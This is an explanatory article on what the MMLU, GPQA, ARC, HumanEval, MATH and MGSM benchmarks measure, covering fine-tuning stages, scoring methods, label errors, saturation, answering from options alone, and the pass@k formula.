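# Fine-tuned language models on MMLU, GPQA, HumanEval, MATH, MGSM and ARC: what the tests measure and why their scores disagree

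## What are the six tests, and what does fine-tuning change in a model?

MMLU, GPQA, ARC, HumanEval, MATH and MGSM are six standard tests, or benchmarks, for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Each is a fixed set of questions, and the score is the percentage the model answers correctly. MMLU covers school and university subjects, GPQA covers graduate-level science, and ARC covers school science. HumanEval consists of short Python programming tasks, MATH of competition mathematics problems, and MGSM of arithmetic word problems in ten languages. Fine-tuning is any further training of an existing model. Developers and researchers run the tests before and after fine-tuning to see whether the model got better or worse.

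Fine-tuning often raises a model's scores on some tests and lowers them on others. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* how scores changed during the last training stage of Olmo 3 Think 7B, a model with seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). MATH rose from 92.4% to 95.1% and MMLU from 74.8% to 77.8%, while HumanEval+, a stricter version of HumanEval, fell from 91.4% to 89.9% and GPQA from 48.6% to 46.2%. The model may have become better at mathematics and worse at science, but a score can also change because the model words its answers differently, because it gets a few more questions right or wrong by chance, or because the training resembled the test. These four pairs of scores alone are not enough to tell which of these happened.

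### From a base model to an assistant

A base model is the product of the first and longest phase of training, in which it learns to predict text. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To generate text, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. This procedure doesn't favour answers over other likely text. After "What is the capital of Peru?" a base model may well continue with "What is the capital of Chile?", since lists of quiz questions are common on the web. It answers more dependably when the prompt makes an answer the likely continuation, for example by ending in "Answer:".

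Fine-tuning further adjusts a model's parameters on a much narrower set of data or rewards, without changing the network's design. A hospital that trains a model on its own notes is fine-tuning it. So is a developer who turns a base model into an assistant, which is called instruction tuning. Fine-tuning is short compared with the training that precedes it. Ettinger and colleagues needed roughly 56 days for the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 Think, about 47 for the base model and 9 for everything after. They tuned it in three stages.

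Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers. An example might be the request "Give me a synonym for happy" with the answer "Cheerful". The model still learns by predicting the next token, but usually only the answer's tokens count. Training raises the probability of each one, given the request and the tokens before it. Other models now write many of the examples. The 7B version of Olmo 3 Think learned from about 2.27 million examples, two thirds of them mathematics or code. Most included long reasoning generated by other models. For one large set of programming problems, the team ran the generated programs and kept only those that passed tests.

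Preference tuning works on pairs of answers to the same request, one better and one worse. If the request is to explain fever to a six-year-old, "Your body gets hot to fight germs" is better than a paragraph about cytokines. The common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), keeps a frozen copy of the model as a reference. For each answer it computes r, the logarithm of the answer's probability now divided by its probability in the copy, and then adjusts the parameters to reduce

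loss = −log σ(β × (r of the better answer − r of the worse answer)).

Here σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that controls how strongly the loss keeps the model close to the copy. The loss falls as the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one. The formula does not measure correctness, and both answers in a pair may be right or both may be wrong.

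It does enter in the third stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes its own answers and a program checks them. For "What is 17 × 23?", an answer ending in 391 earns a reward of 1 and any other earns 0. Ettinger and colleagues built on a method called GRPO, in which the model answers each question several times and the training compares each reward with the group's average. Suppose two answers out of eight are correct. The average reward is 0.25, so the correct answers are 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below, and the training makes the correct answers more probable and the wrong ones less. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. The Olmo team extended the approach beyond mathematics to code, precise instructions and general chat, where some of the rewards were no longer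 strictly checkable.

Not every assistant goes through all three stages. OpenThinker3, another open model, had only SFT, and the Olmo team also trained a series of models by applying RLVR directly to the base model. Base training can also include instruction data. Ettinger and colleagues put such data and worked reasoning into the later part of base training to prepare the model for fine-tuning. A comparison of "before" and "after" instruction tuning can therefore start from a model that has already seen a lot of question answering.

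### How a model answers a test question

A question at about the level of ARC might be: "Which gas do plants take in for photosynthesis? (A) oxygen (B) carbon dioxide (C) nitrogen (D) helium". A zero-shot prompt contains this question and perhaps an instruction. A few-shot prompt adds solved examples before the question, and a "5-shot" prompt has five. The examples especially help a base model, because after five questions answered with a letter, the likely continuation is another letter.

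The tester then has to mark the model's answer right or wrong. Under likelihood scoring, the tester ends the prompt with "Answer:" and reads off the probability the model gives each option, without having it write anything. Suppose the correct answer is B, and the model gives A 0.02, B 0.11, C 0.04 and D 0.01, with most of the rest going to the word "The". The tester takes B, the highest of the four, and marks the question correct, even though the model would probably have begun a sentence if it had been allowed to write.

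Under generative scoring, the model writes freely and a program looks for the answer in its text. The model can write out its reasoning before the final answer, which is called a chain of thought. For example, it might write, "Plants build sugar, which contains carbon, so the gas must contain carbon. The correct answer is (B)." The program's search rules can be narrow. In *GPQA Diamond*, the independent testing company Vals AI asks for exactly that closing sentence and accepts a bracketed letter after "answer is", "Answer:" or a close variant. A model that reasoned correctly but ended with "so it must be carbon dioxide" would get no credit.

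This form of likelihood scoring works only on tests with answer options, which here are MMLU, GPQA and ARC. On HumanEval, MATH and MGSM, the model must write out a program or a number. Ettinger and colleagues evaluated their instruction-tuned models with zero-shot prompts and generative scoring on every test in this list that they used, and removed the models' preliminary reasoning before grading.

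### The six tests side by side

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues wrote MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) and MATH. David Rein and colleagues created GPQA, the "Google-proof" question set, and Peter Clark and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI created ARC (the AI2 Reasoning Challenge). Mark Chen and colleagues at OpenAI wrote HumanEval. Freda Shi and colleagues made MGSM (Multilingual Grade School Math) by having a set of English problems translated.

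| Test | Year | Authors | Subject | Test items | Answer format | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 2020 | Hendrycks and colleagues | 57 school, university and professional subjects | 14,042 | One of four options | 25% |
| GPQA | 2023 | Rein and colleagues | Graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry | 448; 198 in the "Diamond" subset | One of four options | 25% |
| ARC | 2018 | Clark and colleagues | School science | 1,172 in the Challenge set; 2,376 in the Easy set | One of, nearly always, four options | About 25% |
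| HumanEval | 2021 | Chen and colleagues | Short Python functions | 164 | Program that must pass tests | About 0% |
| MATH | 2021 | Hendrycks and colleagues | Competition mathematics | 5,000; often a subset of 500 | Number or expression | Near 0% |
| MGSM | 2022 | Shi and colleagues | Arithmetic word problems | 250 in each of ten languages | Whole number | Near 0% |

The guessing column helps in interpreting low scores. A score of 30% on GPQA is little evidence that a model can do the test, because guessing alone would earn about 25%, whereas a model that scores 30% on MATH has solved about 1,500 problems.

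The AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC) shares its name with ARC-AGI, a better-known family of tests that François Chollet began in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. ARC-AGI does not test school science. In its first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The third version uses interactive environments. An "ARC" score in a 2026 announcement nearly always refers to ARC-AGI. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for a model released in September 2026, lists scores of 98.5%, 95.0% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-1, 2 and 3, but no score on the AI2 Reasoning Challenge.

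### Where the tests stand in late 2026

Researchers call a test saturated when the best models all score so close to the top that it no longer separates them. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, describes this effect with an S-shaped curve for each test that plots the expected score against a model's general capability. The curve is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. On a standard curve of this shape, the same gain in capability that raises one model's score from 50% to 73% raises another's only from 95% to 98%.

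Of the six tests, GPQA's Diamond subset has stayed in use for frontier models the longest. In Epoch AI's records, Claude 2 scored 35% on it in July 2023, Claude 3 Opus 47% in February 2024 and Grok 4 87% in July 2025. By February 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reported 94.3% for the model of that name, which left little room for improvement. In September, OpenAI listed GPT-6 Astra at 96.0%, Gemini 3.8 Flash at 95.3%, GPT-5.6 Sol at 94.6% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 93.7%. The difference between the highest and lowest of these four scores is four or five questions out of 198.

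The order of the models within that spread is also not very reliable. In OpenAI's table, Gemini 3.8 Flash scores higher than OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol, but Vals AI measured Sol at 95.2% and Gemini at 94.4%. Vals AI has since archived the test and no longer runs it on new models.

Refusals can make a far larger difference than either gap. Claude Fable 5 has safeguards that block some questions in biology and other sensitive fields. Vals AI ran it with an option that sends refused questions to another Claude model, and the score was 93.18%. With refusals counted as failures, it was 55.56%, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The lower score reflects what a user gets from Fable 5 alone, but it is a poor guide to how much science the model has learned.

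Recent frontier scores on the other five tests are hard to find because developers have largely stopped publishing them. OpenAI's page for GPT-6 Astra includes GPQA Diamond but none of the rest. Google DeepMind's February model card included GPQA Diamond and a multilingual version of MMLU, but its product page for the successor model, Gemini 4, compares models on 17 benchmarks and indices, none of them among the six. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, from June, has a section on GPQA Diamond. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, from September, has no such section, though it keeps one on a multilingual MMLU.

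Older and smaller models leave little room for improvement on those five tests. OpenAI reported 96.3% on ARC's Challenge set for GPT-4 in 2023, and Anthropic reported 91.6% on MGSM for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. Akhtar and Reuel (2026) use HumanEval as their example of a test that saturated quickly. Ettinger and colleagues measured 96.7% on MATH and 90.1% on MMLU for Qwen 3 VL 32B Think, a 2025 model small enough to run on a single well-equipped machine. Readers can safely treat all six tests as saturated for the strongest models of late 2026.

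Most people who fine-tune a model start from an open-weight model, usually a small one, whose developer has published its parameters so that anyone can train it further. Scores among open-weight models still vary widely. In Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 family, the smallest model scores 43.4% on GPQA Diamond and 67.4% on multilingual MMLU, while the largest scores 84.3% and 88.4%. The ten open-weight models that Ettinger and colleagues compare range from 36.2% to 96.7% on MATH and from 42.9% to 92.3% on HumanEval+. When the team revised its set of tests for Olmo 3, it dropped some as saturated or noisy but kept MMLU, MATH and HumanEval+ and added GPQA.

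Frontier developers and people who fine-tune models also use tests for different purposes. A frontier developer wants to show that a new model beats its rivals, which a test can't do if every model scores 95%. Someone who fine-tunes a model on, say, legal documents also wants to know what the training broke. A test near its ceiling can still show this, because a fall from 95% to 80% on MATH is easy to see. Easier tests can reveal losses in small models, since a model that can only guess at GPQA may still get most of ARC right. MGSM can show whether training on English text has reduced the model's ability in Swahili or Thai, which the English versions of the other five tests cannot.

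However, the range in which the tests separate open-weight models is shrinking. In April 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), another independent tester, found that Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5 27B both scored 86% on GPQA Diamond, though Qwen was three points ahead on the firm's overall index, mainly because it was better at agentic tasks, in which a model acts over many steps. By September Vals AI had recorded a score of 88.9% for a newer 27-billion-parameter model, Qwen 3.8 27B.

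## What do MMLU, GPQA and ARC measure?

MMLU, GPQA and ARC all use multiple-choice questions, but the questions have different origins, which considerably affect what a right answer is evidence of. Students collected the MMLU questions from existing exams and textbooks. Specialists wrote the GPQA questions specifically for the test and tried them out on each other. The ARC questions come from school science tests, and two simple programs were used to pick out the hard ones.

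### MMLU: exam questions from the web

In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) wanted to measure the knowledge a model acquires in base training. Until then, researchers had usually trained a model on examples of a task before testing it on that task. Hendrycks's team tested GPT-3 without such training, with at most five solved examples in the prompt, so a good score had to come from what it had already learned. They also wanted to test problem solving, and used multiple-choice questions because free text is hard to grade.

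Graduate and undergraduate students collected MMLU's 15,908 questions by hand from free online sources. These included practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination and the US medical licensing exam, undergraduate course material, and questions for readers of Oxford University Press books. They range in level from elementary mathematics to professional law, and each of the 57 subjects has at least 100 test questions.

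Many MMLU questions mainly require recalling a fact, while others require only reasoning. In one mathematics example, 4 daps are worth 7 yaps, 5 yaps are worth 3 baps, and the model must convert 42 baps into daps. The units are invented, so the model has to work out that 42 baps are 42 × 5/3 = 70 yaps, and that 70 yaps are 70 × 4/7 = 40 daps. The largest version of GPT-3, the strongest general model of 2020, scored 43.9% overall, but its results ranged from 69% on US foreign policy to 26% on college chemistry. Nine of its ten worst subjects involved a lot of calculation. It could complete a sentence listing the order of arithmetic operations, but it completed "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3.

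The overall MMLU score averages over questions that need calculation and questions that need factual knowledge. A fine-tuned model that has learned to write out its calculations can therefore score higher without knowing any more law or history, and only the scores by subject would show where the gain came from.

The paper gives two human scores. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, got 34.5%. If a person knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses the rest among four options, the expected score is k + (1 − k)/4, so 34.5% corresponds to knowing about 13% of the answers. The expert score of 89.8% is an estimate for an imaginary team with a top candidate for every subject. Where statistics existed for the real exam, Hendrycks and colleagues used the 95th-percentile score, which is about 87% for medical licensing. Elsewhere they made "an educated guess". No group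 of experts took the test to produce the 89.8% figure, so a model that scores 90% has not beaten a real one.

The same paper contains an early hint that fine-tuning matters. UnifiedQA, an 11-billion-parameter model that other researchers had fine-tuned on several question-answering datasets, scored 48.9% with no further training. The 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 26.0%, about the same as guessing. The two started from different base models, so the gap can't be attributed to fine-tuning alone, but it seems unlikely that UnifiedQA simply knew that much more about the 57 subjects.

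### How many MMLU answers are wrong?

The students copied questions from many formats, and the copying introduced errors into some of them. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts check 100 randomly chosen questions from each subject. These 5,700 questions are called MMLU-Redux. The experts first checked whether each question and its options were clear. If so, they checked whether exactly one option was right and whether MMLU marks that option as correct.

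In virology, 57% of the checked questions had an error, and roughly a third of them had the wrong option marked as correct. More than 20% of the questions in logical fallacies and college chemistry also had errors. Some chemistry questions that ran over several lines in the original had part of the question listed as option A and were missing option D. One econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that it doesn't include. Professional law questions are based on US law but don't specify this.

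More than 9% of the checked questions were faulty. The sample takes 100 questions from every subject regardless of the subject's size, so its error rate differs from the rate for MMLU as a whole, which Gema and colleagues estimate at 6.49%, or about 910 of the 14,042 test questions. Other benchmarks also contain faulty questions. *Fantastic Bugs* (2025) describes a statistical method for flagging suspicious questions and tests it on nine widely used benchmarks. In the best case, 84% of the flagged questions turned out to be problematic.

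Errors in the questions can change which model looks best. Gema and colleagues compared ten leading models of 2024 on MMLU's virology questions, first using all of them and then only the sound ones. Scores ranged from 55% to 60% on the full set and from 86% to 93% on the sound questions. Llama 3.1 405B moved from eighth to joint first, and an older GPT-4 from joint third to last. These changes in rank rest on few questions, since only 43 of the 100 checked were sound and the difference between 86% and 93% is three questions.

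In another of their results, the same GPT-4 fell from 91% on all the human sexuality questions to 43% on the sound ones. Faulty questions can't explain this drop, because more than four fifths of the questions would have to be bad, and even in virology only 57% are. The scores on all questions came from HELM, a public leaderboard, so the models probably ran under different conditions, and refusals or unreadable answers may account for the drop.

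A fixed set of errors distorts a comparison of one model before and after fine-tuning less than a comparison between different models, because the same faulty questions count both times. If the model improves by 3 points on the sound questions and not at all on the faulty ones, the measured gain is 0.935 × 3, or about 2.8 points. The errors matter more for high-scoring models. A model that answers every sound question correctly can still lose up to 6.5 points, and it can recover them only by matching wrong or arbitrary answer keys.

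In MMLU's professional law and formal logic subjects, Gema and colleagues found that models scored at least as well on faulty questions as on sound ones. They suggest that the models may have memorised the faulty questions during base training. That is possible, but some of these questions are only unclear, and a reader can often tell what the writer meant.

### GPQA: questions that outsiders could not look up

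Nobody had published GPQA's questions before, because the team paid people to write them. David Rein, the test's lead author, describes the process in a post on the website of NYU. For each question it went roughly as follows:

1. An expert in biology, physics or chemistry wrote a question with four options.
2. A second expert in the same field answered it and commented on it.
3. The writer revised the question, once.
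4. A third expert answered the revised version.
5. Three people with expertise in other fields tried to answer it, with the whole web at their disposal.

The people in the last step could earn large bonuses for correct answers and spent an average of over 35 minutes on each question. The whole test cost about $120,000, and the experts earned almost $100 an hour.

*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), which uses GPQA as one of its tests, reports that the outsiders still scored only 34%. By the formula above, this corresponds to knowing 12% of the answers. This low score is why the questions are called "Google-proof". Experts in the right field scored 65%. They disagreed with the question's writer on the other 35%, but in a quarter of those cases they later described a mistake of their own. Counting these cases as agreement raises their score to 74%.

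Rein estimates that 74% of the collected questions have one objectively correct answer. The true share of bad questions may well be below 26%, because experts can also disagree over a good question when one of them makes a mistake or lacks some piece of knowledge.

The team then selected the 198 Diamond questions. On each, either both experts had answered correctly, or one had and the other had made a demonstrable mistake. Most of the outsiders also had to have answered wrongly. The experts' 65% score comes from all the questions the team collected, before any selection, so it is a poor baseline for Diamond. It is often used as one, though, and Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page, for example, describes Diamond as the set on which PhD experts achieve 65%. The selection raises the experts' score on Diamond because it favors questions they answered correctly. New experts would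 do somewhat worse, since they would not happen to know the same things, but passing 65% on Diamond still does not show that a model has overtaken PhD scientists.

The selection does not remove every error, since an expert can agree with the writer for the wrong reason. Rein estimates that between 74% and 100% of Diamond questions are sound, and guesses that the share is near the top of that range. Later scores partly support his guess. Artificial Analysis measured GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%, or about 191 of the 198 questions, so at most about seven have a listed answer that a model cannot reach. But a model can reach the listed answer even when a question is unsound. As Rein points out, some mistakes are predictable, and a solver who understands how question writers go wrong can still choose the option they had in mind. He expects gains near the ceiling to come increasingly from this skill, which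 is not what people have in mind when they read a GPQA score.

### ARC: what two simple programs got wrong

In *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018) collected 7,787 science questions from tests for American grades 3 to 9, roughly ages 8 to 13. About two thirds came from one unnamed company and most of the rest from state exams, such as those of Massachusetts and New York. The team left out questions with diagrams.

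Simple programs could answer a large part of earlier collections of this kind, so progress on the easy questions could be mistaken for progress on all of them. Clark and colleagues therefore ran two such programs and put the 2,590 questions that both got wrong into ARC's Challenge set. The remaining 5,197 became the Easy set.

The first program was a search engine over 280 gigabytes of web text. For every option, it searched for the question together with that option, and it chose the option whose best matching sentence scored highest. The second program used word association. For two words or phrases x and y, it computed

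PMI(x, y) = log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ],

where p(x, y) is the probability that both occur within the same ten words of text, and p(x) and p(y) are the probabilities of each alone. Suppose x occurs in 1% of such windows and y in 2%. If they were unrelated, they would occur together in 0.02% of windows. If they actually do so in 0.2%, the ratio is 10 and the PMI is log 10, about 2.3. The program averaged this over all pairs of phrases from the question and an option, and chose the option with the highest average.

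Both programs correctly answered a question about which property of air a barometer measures, because many sentences on the web say that barometers measure air pressure. That question went into the Easy set. Both programs failed on "Which property of a mineral can be determined just by looking at it?", which has the options luster, mass, weight and hardness. No sentence in the web text resembled the correct answer, luster, and "mineral" occurs unusually often near "hardness" and "mass".

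In 2018 the filter worked as intended. Six more systems, including neural networks that did well on other tests, scored between 24% and 27% on the Challenge set, where guessing scores 25%. Five of the six scored over 50% on the Easy set.

For current models, however, membership in the Challenge set is weak evidence that a question is difficult. A question is in the set because two particular programs failed to answer it with one particular collection of text. When Clark and colleagues gave the search program a different collection, its score on the same Challenge questions rose from 1% to 20%. The exam boards' grade levels also provide no evidence that the Challenge questions are harder for children. Grade 8 questions make up 41.4% of the Challenge set and 41.2% of the Easy set, and the other grades are nearly as evenly matched. The paper reports no human score. A modern language model doesn't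 need to find one sentence that contains both the question and its answer, and the team estimated that a modest collection of web sentences contained the relevant knowledge for 95% of the Challenge questions.

The filter may also have concentrated questions with wrong answer keys in the Challenge set, because a program that chooses the truly correct option on such a question is marked wrong.

### Recall, inference and elimination

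A right answer to the question about minerals doesn't show how a student reached it, because different routes earn the same mark. One student may remember from class that luster is the property you can see. Another may remember only that luster is the way a surface reflects light, and work out that looking is enough because reflected light is visible. A third may never have met the word but can rule out the other options, since measuring mass or weight takes a scale and testing hardness takes a scratch.

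Whether a question needs inference also depends on what the solver already knows. *A Systematic Classification of Knowledge, Reasoning, and Context within the ARC Dataset* (Boratko, Padigela and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a question about how giant redwoods change energy from one form to another. Someone who knows that trees turn solar energy into chemical energy only has to match the words, while someone who knows this about plants in general also has to use the fact that redwoods are plants. A model trained on far more text than any person could read will more often know the more specific fact, so it may need only one step for a question that took a pupil or a 2018 program two.

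Boratko and colleagues asked ten annotators to label 192 Challenge questions by the knowledge and reasoning they require, with at least three annotators for each question. The annotators agreed reasonably well on knowledge, where the most common label was "basic facts", but no better than chance on reasoning. They were unanimous about the main type of reasoning for only 27 questions. This may be partly because they could give several labels and ranked them differently. Even so, if trained people cannot agree on what reasoning a question requires, a score on such questions is hard to interpret as a measure of reasoning.

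GPQA's questions assume far more knowledge, but elimination works on them too. Rein discusses a question from quantum computing about a noisy process that partly scrambles a quantum state. Physicists describe such a process with a list of matrices called Kraus operators. A solver could recall the list for this process or derive it, but can rule out some options without doing either, because every valid list must keep the total probability at 1. If an option multiplies the identity matrix by a and three other standard matrices each by b, this requires a² + 3b² = 1. An option with a² = 1 − p and b² = p/3 passes, but one with a² = 1 − p and b² = p/4 fails. One expert who checked the question started the full calculation, made a careless mistake, and said afterwards that elimination would have found the answer. The question also contained a misused term and an error in a coefficient, but a physicist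 could still tell which option was meant.

### Do the usual labels fit?

Papers tend to introduce these tests with a stock phrase. *SafeTuneBed* (2025), a toolkit for testing the safety of fine-tuned models, calls MMLU a strong indicator of "general knowledge and reasoning abilities". *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) describes ARC as a test of "commonsense and scientific reasoning". *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* says GPQA Diamond problems demand "deep, multi-step scientific reasoning".

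The phrase fairly describes MMLU as a whole, but it doesn't show how much each part contributes to a given score or to a change in that score. For ARC, "science facts at school level" would be closer to what Boratko and colleagues' annotators could agree on.

Sources disagree about what GPQA measures. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) treats it as representative of a generation of reasoning tests. From the New World's *GPQA is not a reasoning benchmark* argues that it measures the retrieval of specialist information. The way the GPQA team chose the questions gives the second view some support. The people who failed were highly educated, had plenty of time and could search the web, but they lacked training in the field. A large gap between experts and outsiders is therefore mostly a sign of specialist knowledge. But training in a field also teaches people how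 to carry out its calculations, and the quantum computing question requires both knowledge and calculation. Neither the selection method nor the score can separate the two.

### Answering without the question

Hiding the question is a more direct way to find out what a multiple-choice score depends on. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) tested 12 models on 1,000 random questions from each of ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA. The models saw both the question and the options in one condition, and only the options in the other. In each condition, they answered once directly and once after reasoning.

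When given only the answer options, without the questions, every model scored well above the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC. The table shows the options-only results for six of the models.

| Model | ARC, direct | ARC, with reasoning | MMLU, direct | MMLU, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.1% | 53.5% | 46.5% | 45.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.1% | 51.8% | 45.7% | 48.8% |
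| GPT-5 Mini | 46.4% | 52.9% | 42.6% | 49.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 45.3% | 48.4% | 41.7% | 44.4% |
| Command R | 45.3% | 44.4% | 38.8% | 40.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 43.3% | 44.4% | 39.7% | 38.9% |

Some of the successes behind these scores come from flaws in the options. One ARC question asks which of four things best demonstrates a reaction that gives off heat: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the engine because it was the only thing not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also correct, the model chose the bottle.

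But most of the reasoning the models wrote out was more legitimate. They recalled facts about the options, rejected statements that are false in any context, or worked out what the question must have been. When a model tried this last approach on ARC, its guess matched the meaning of the real question 83% of the time if its answer was right and 9% if it was wrong. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) had already reported this approach in an older model, a LLaMA. The model's reconstructed question matched the original in 42% of the 43 ARC cases where that question led to the right answer and one of the options answered it.

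The models may instead have seen the test questions in training and reproduced them from memory when given the options. Balepur and colleagues could not rule this out, though none of the reconstructed questions matched the original word for word. A model's written reasoning also doesn't reliably show how it reached its answer. The researchers checked that the reasoning fitted the chosen option, and that models mentioned the tampering or changed their answer when the options were altered. They treat the reasoning as soft evidence.

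On ARC and MMLU, models scored much higher when they saw the question than when they saw only the answer options, so their normal scores did not come from the options alone. The results were more worrying on SuperGPQA, a separate graduate-level test with 285 subjects. When GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R answered directly, they scored about the same with and without the question. When they reasoned first, the question made a clear difference. These results can't be assumed to hold for GPQA.

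### How much does a chain of thought add?

When models saw the full question, reasoning significantly raised accuracy in 25 or 27 of the 36 combinations of model and test; Balepur and colleagues give both counts. When models saw only the options, reasoning helped in 15. The effect therefore comes mostly from thinking about the question. Raising the reasoning effort of three models from low to medium and high made their texts longer but did not significantly raise accuracy, even with the full question.

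This is some evidence that inference contributes to the scores, but it does not measure how much, because a chain of thought can also help a model recall a fact or go through the options one by one. ARC is also close to saturated, so strong models have little left to gain on it, however much reasoning its questions need. The size of the gain is therefore a poor way to rank the three tests by how much reasoning they require.

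Balepur and colleagues also made the comparison after fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 3B, a small instruction-tuned model, in two ways. They used SFT to train one version to give the correct option directly, and GRPO to reward the other for reasoning that led to the correct option. Both versions beat chance with the question hidden. The GRPO version outperformed the SFT version mainly when the question was shown, which suggests that it had learned more than how to exploit the options. Anyone who fine-tunes a model can run the same check on ARC or MMLU. If the score with the options alone rises as much as the normal score, the model has probably become better at handling answer options, and the gain is little evidence that it knows more science or law.

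## What do HumanEval, MATH and MGSM measure?

On HumanEval, MATH and MGSM, the model writes its own answer instead of choosing an option. A correct program or expression can take many forms, so the tester needs an automatic way to recognise them. The tester runs HumanEval programs on some inputs and checks the results, and for MATH and MGSM compares only the final answer with a stored one. Both methods accept some faulty work and reject some good work.

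### HumanEval: programs that must pass tests

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) used HumanEval to test Codex, a GPT model they had fine-tuned on public code from the code-sharing site GitHub. They wrote all 164 problems by hand because GitHub already contained solutions to many published problems. Each problem gives the first line of a Python function and a description of what it should do, often with examples, and the model writes the rest.

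One HumanEval problem is to add up the odd numbers in the even positions of a list. For example, [5, 8, 7, 1] gives 12, because Python counts positions from 0 and the even positions hold 5 and 7. The solution fits on one line, but only 17% of the largest Codex model's attempts were correct. The same model was correct in 90% of its attempts at writing a function that adds 1 to every number in a list, and in 0.5% of its attempts at writing one that decodes text scrambled in groups of three characters.

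HumanEval problems have an average of 7.7 unit tests each. A unit test calls the function with a particular input and checks the output, and the function must pass every test. HumanEval doesn't compare the program's text with a reference solution, because two correct programs can look very different. When Chen and colleagues tried BLEU, a common measure of textual similarity, Codex's wrong programs often scored higher than its correct ones.

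### The pass@k formula

A model that picks its tokens at random may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Chen and colleagues therefore reported pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes all the tests. The obvious way to measure it is to generate k programs per problem and see whether any of them passes. But this gives only a yes or no for each problem, and the result varies a lot from run to run. Instead, the team generated a larger number n of programs (200 in their case), counted the c correct ones, and computed for each problem

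pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, or zero if b is larger than a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k programs that contain no correct one. The test score is the average over all problems.

If 3 out of 10 programs are correct, pass@1 is 1 − 7/10 = 0.30. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten programs, and 21 of them contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92.

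A simpler formula takes c/n as the chance of success on each attempt and computes 1 − (1 − c/n)^k. In the same example, it gives 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83. Its estimates are too low on average. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, so that the true pass@2 is 0.75, and a tester estimates it from two programs. There is a 25% chance that both fail, a 50% chance that exactly one passes, and a 25% chance that both pass. The simpler formula gives 0, 0.75 and 1 in these cases, which averages 0.625. The formula with combinations gives 0, 1 and 1, which averages 0.75, the true value.

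The simpler formula gives too low a score because it treats the k attempts as draws from the pool with replacement, so the same failed program can count twice. The error shrinks as n grows, so a team that generated 200 programs per problem would report a higher score than a team that generated 20 with the same model. With the unbiased formula, the expected score is the same for any n of at least k.

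Pass@k for large k also differs from pass@1 because it gives the model credit for its best attempt, which a user without tests could not pick out. Codex-S, a version of Codex further fine-tuned on standalone functions, solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt and 77.5% within 100. When Chen and colleagues chose one of the 100 programs for each problem by average token log-probability, without running any tests, 44.5% of the chosen programs were correct.

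Testers can also avoid random sampling. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), for instance, uses pass@1 with greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable token. Each problem then scores 0 or 1, and one problem changes the overall score by about 0.6 percentage points.

### What more tests revealed

Seven or eight tests can miss a bug. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a function that should return the common elements of two lists in sorted order. ChatGPT's program sorted the elements and then turned them into a set, a Python data type that does not keep order. The program passed every original test but failed when both lists were [6, 8, 1].

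To find such bugs, the team asked ChatGPT for about 30 difficult inputs per problem and then altered them automatically, for example by adding 1 to a number or removing an item from a list. They ran each model's program and a reference solution on all the inputs and compared the outputs. The resulting benchmark, HumanEval+, has the same 164 problems as HumanEval, with an average of 764 tests per problem. The team counted an average of 9.6 tests per problem in the original, or 7.3 excluding four problems that have over 100 random tests each.

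Liu and colleagues tested 26 models, and nearly all the scores fell. The table shows pass@1 for five of the models, with greedy decoding and with random sampling.

| Model | HumanEval, greedy | HumanEval+, greedy | HumanEval, sampled | HumanEval+, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% | – | – |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% | 69.4% | 62.5% |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama 34B | 73.2% | 64.6% | 61.6% | 54.5% |
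| Phind-CodeLlama 34B | 71.3% | 67.1% | 71.6% | 67.0% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 51.8% | 42.7% | 52.0% | 43.1% |

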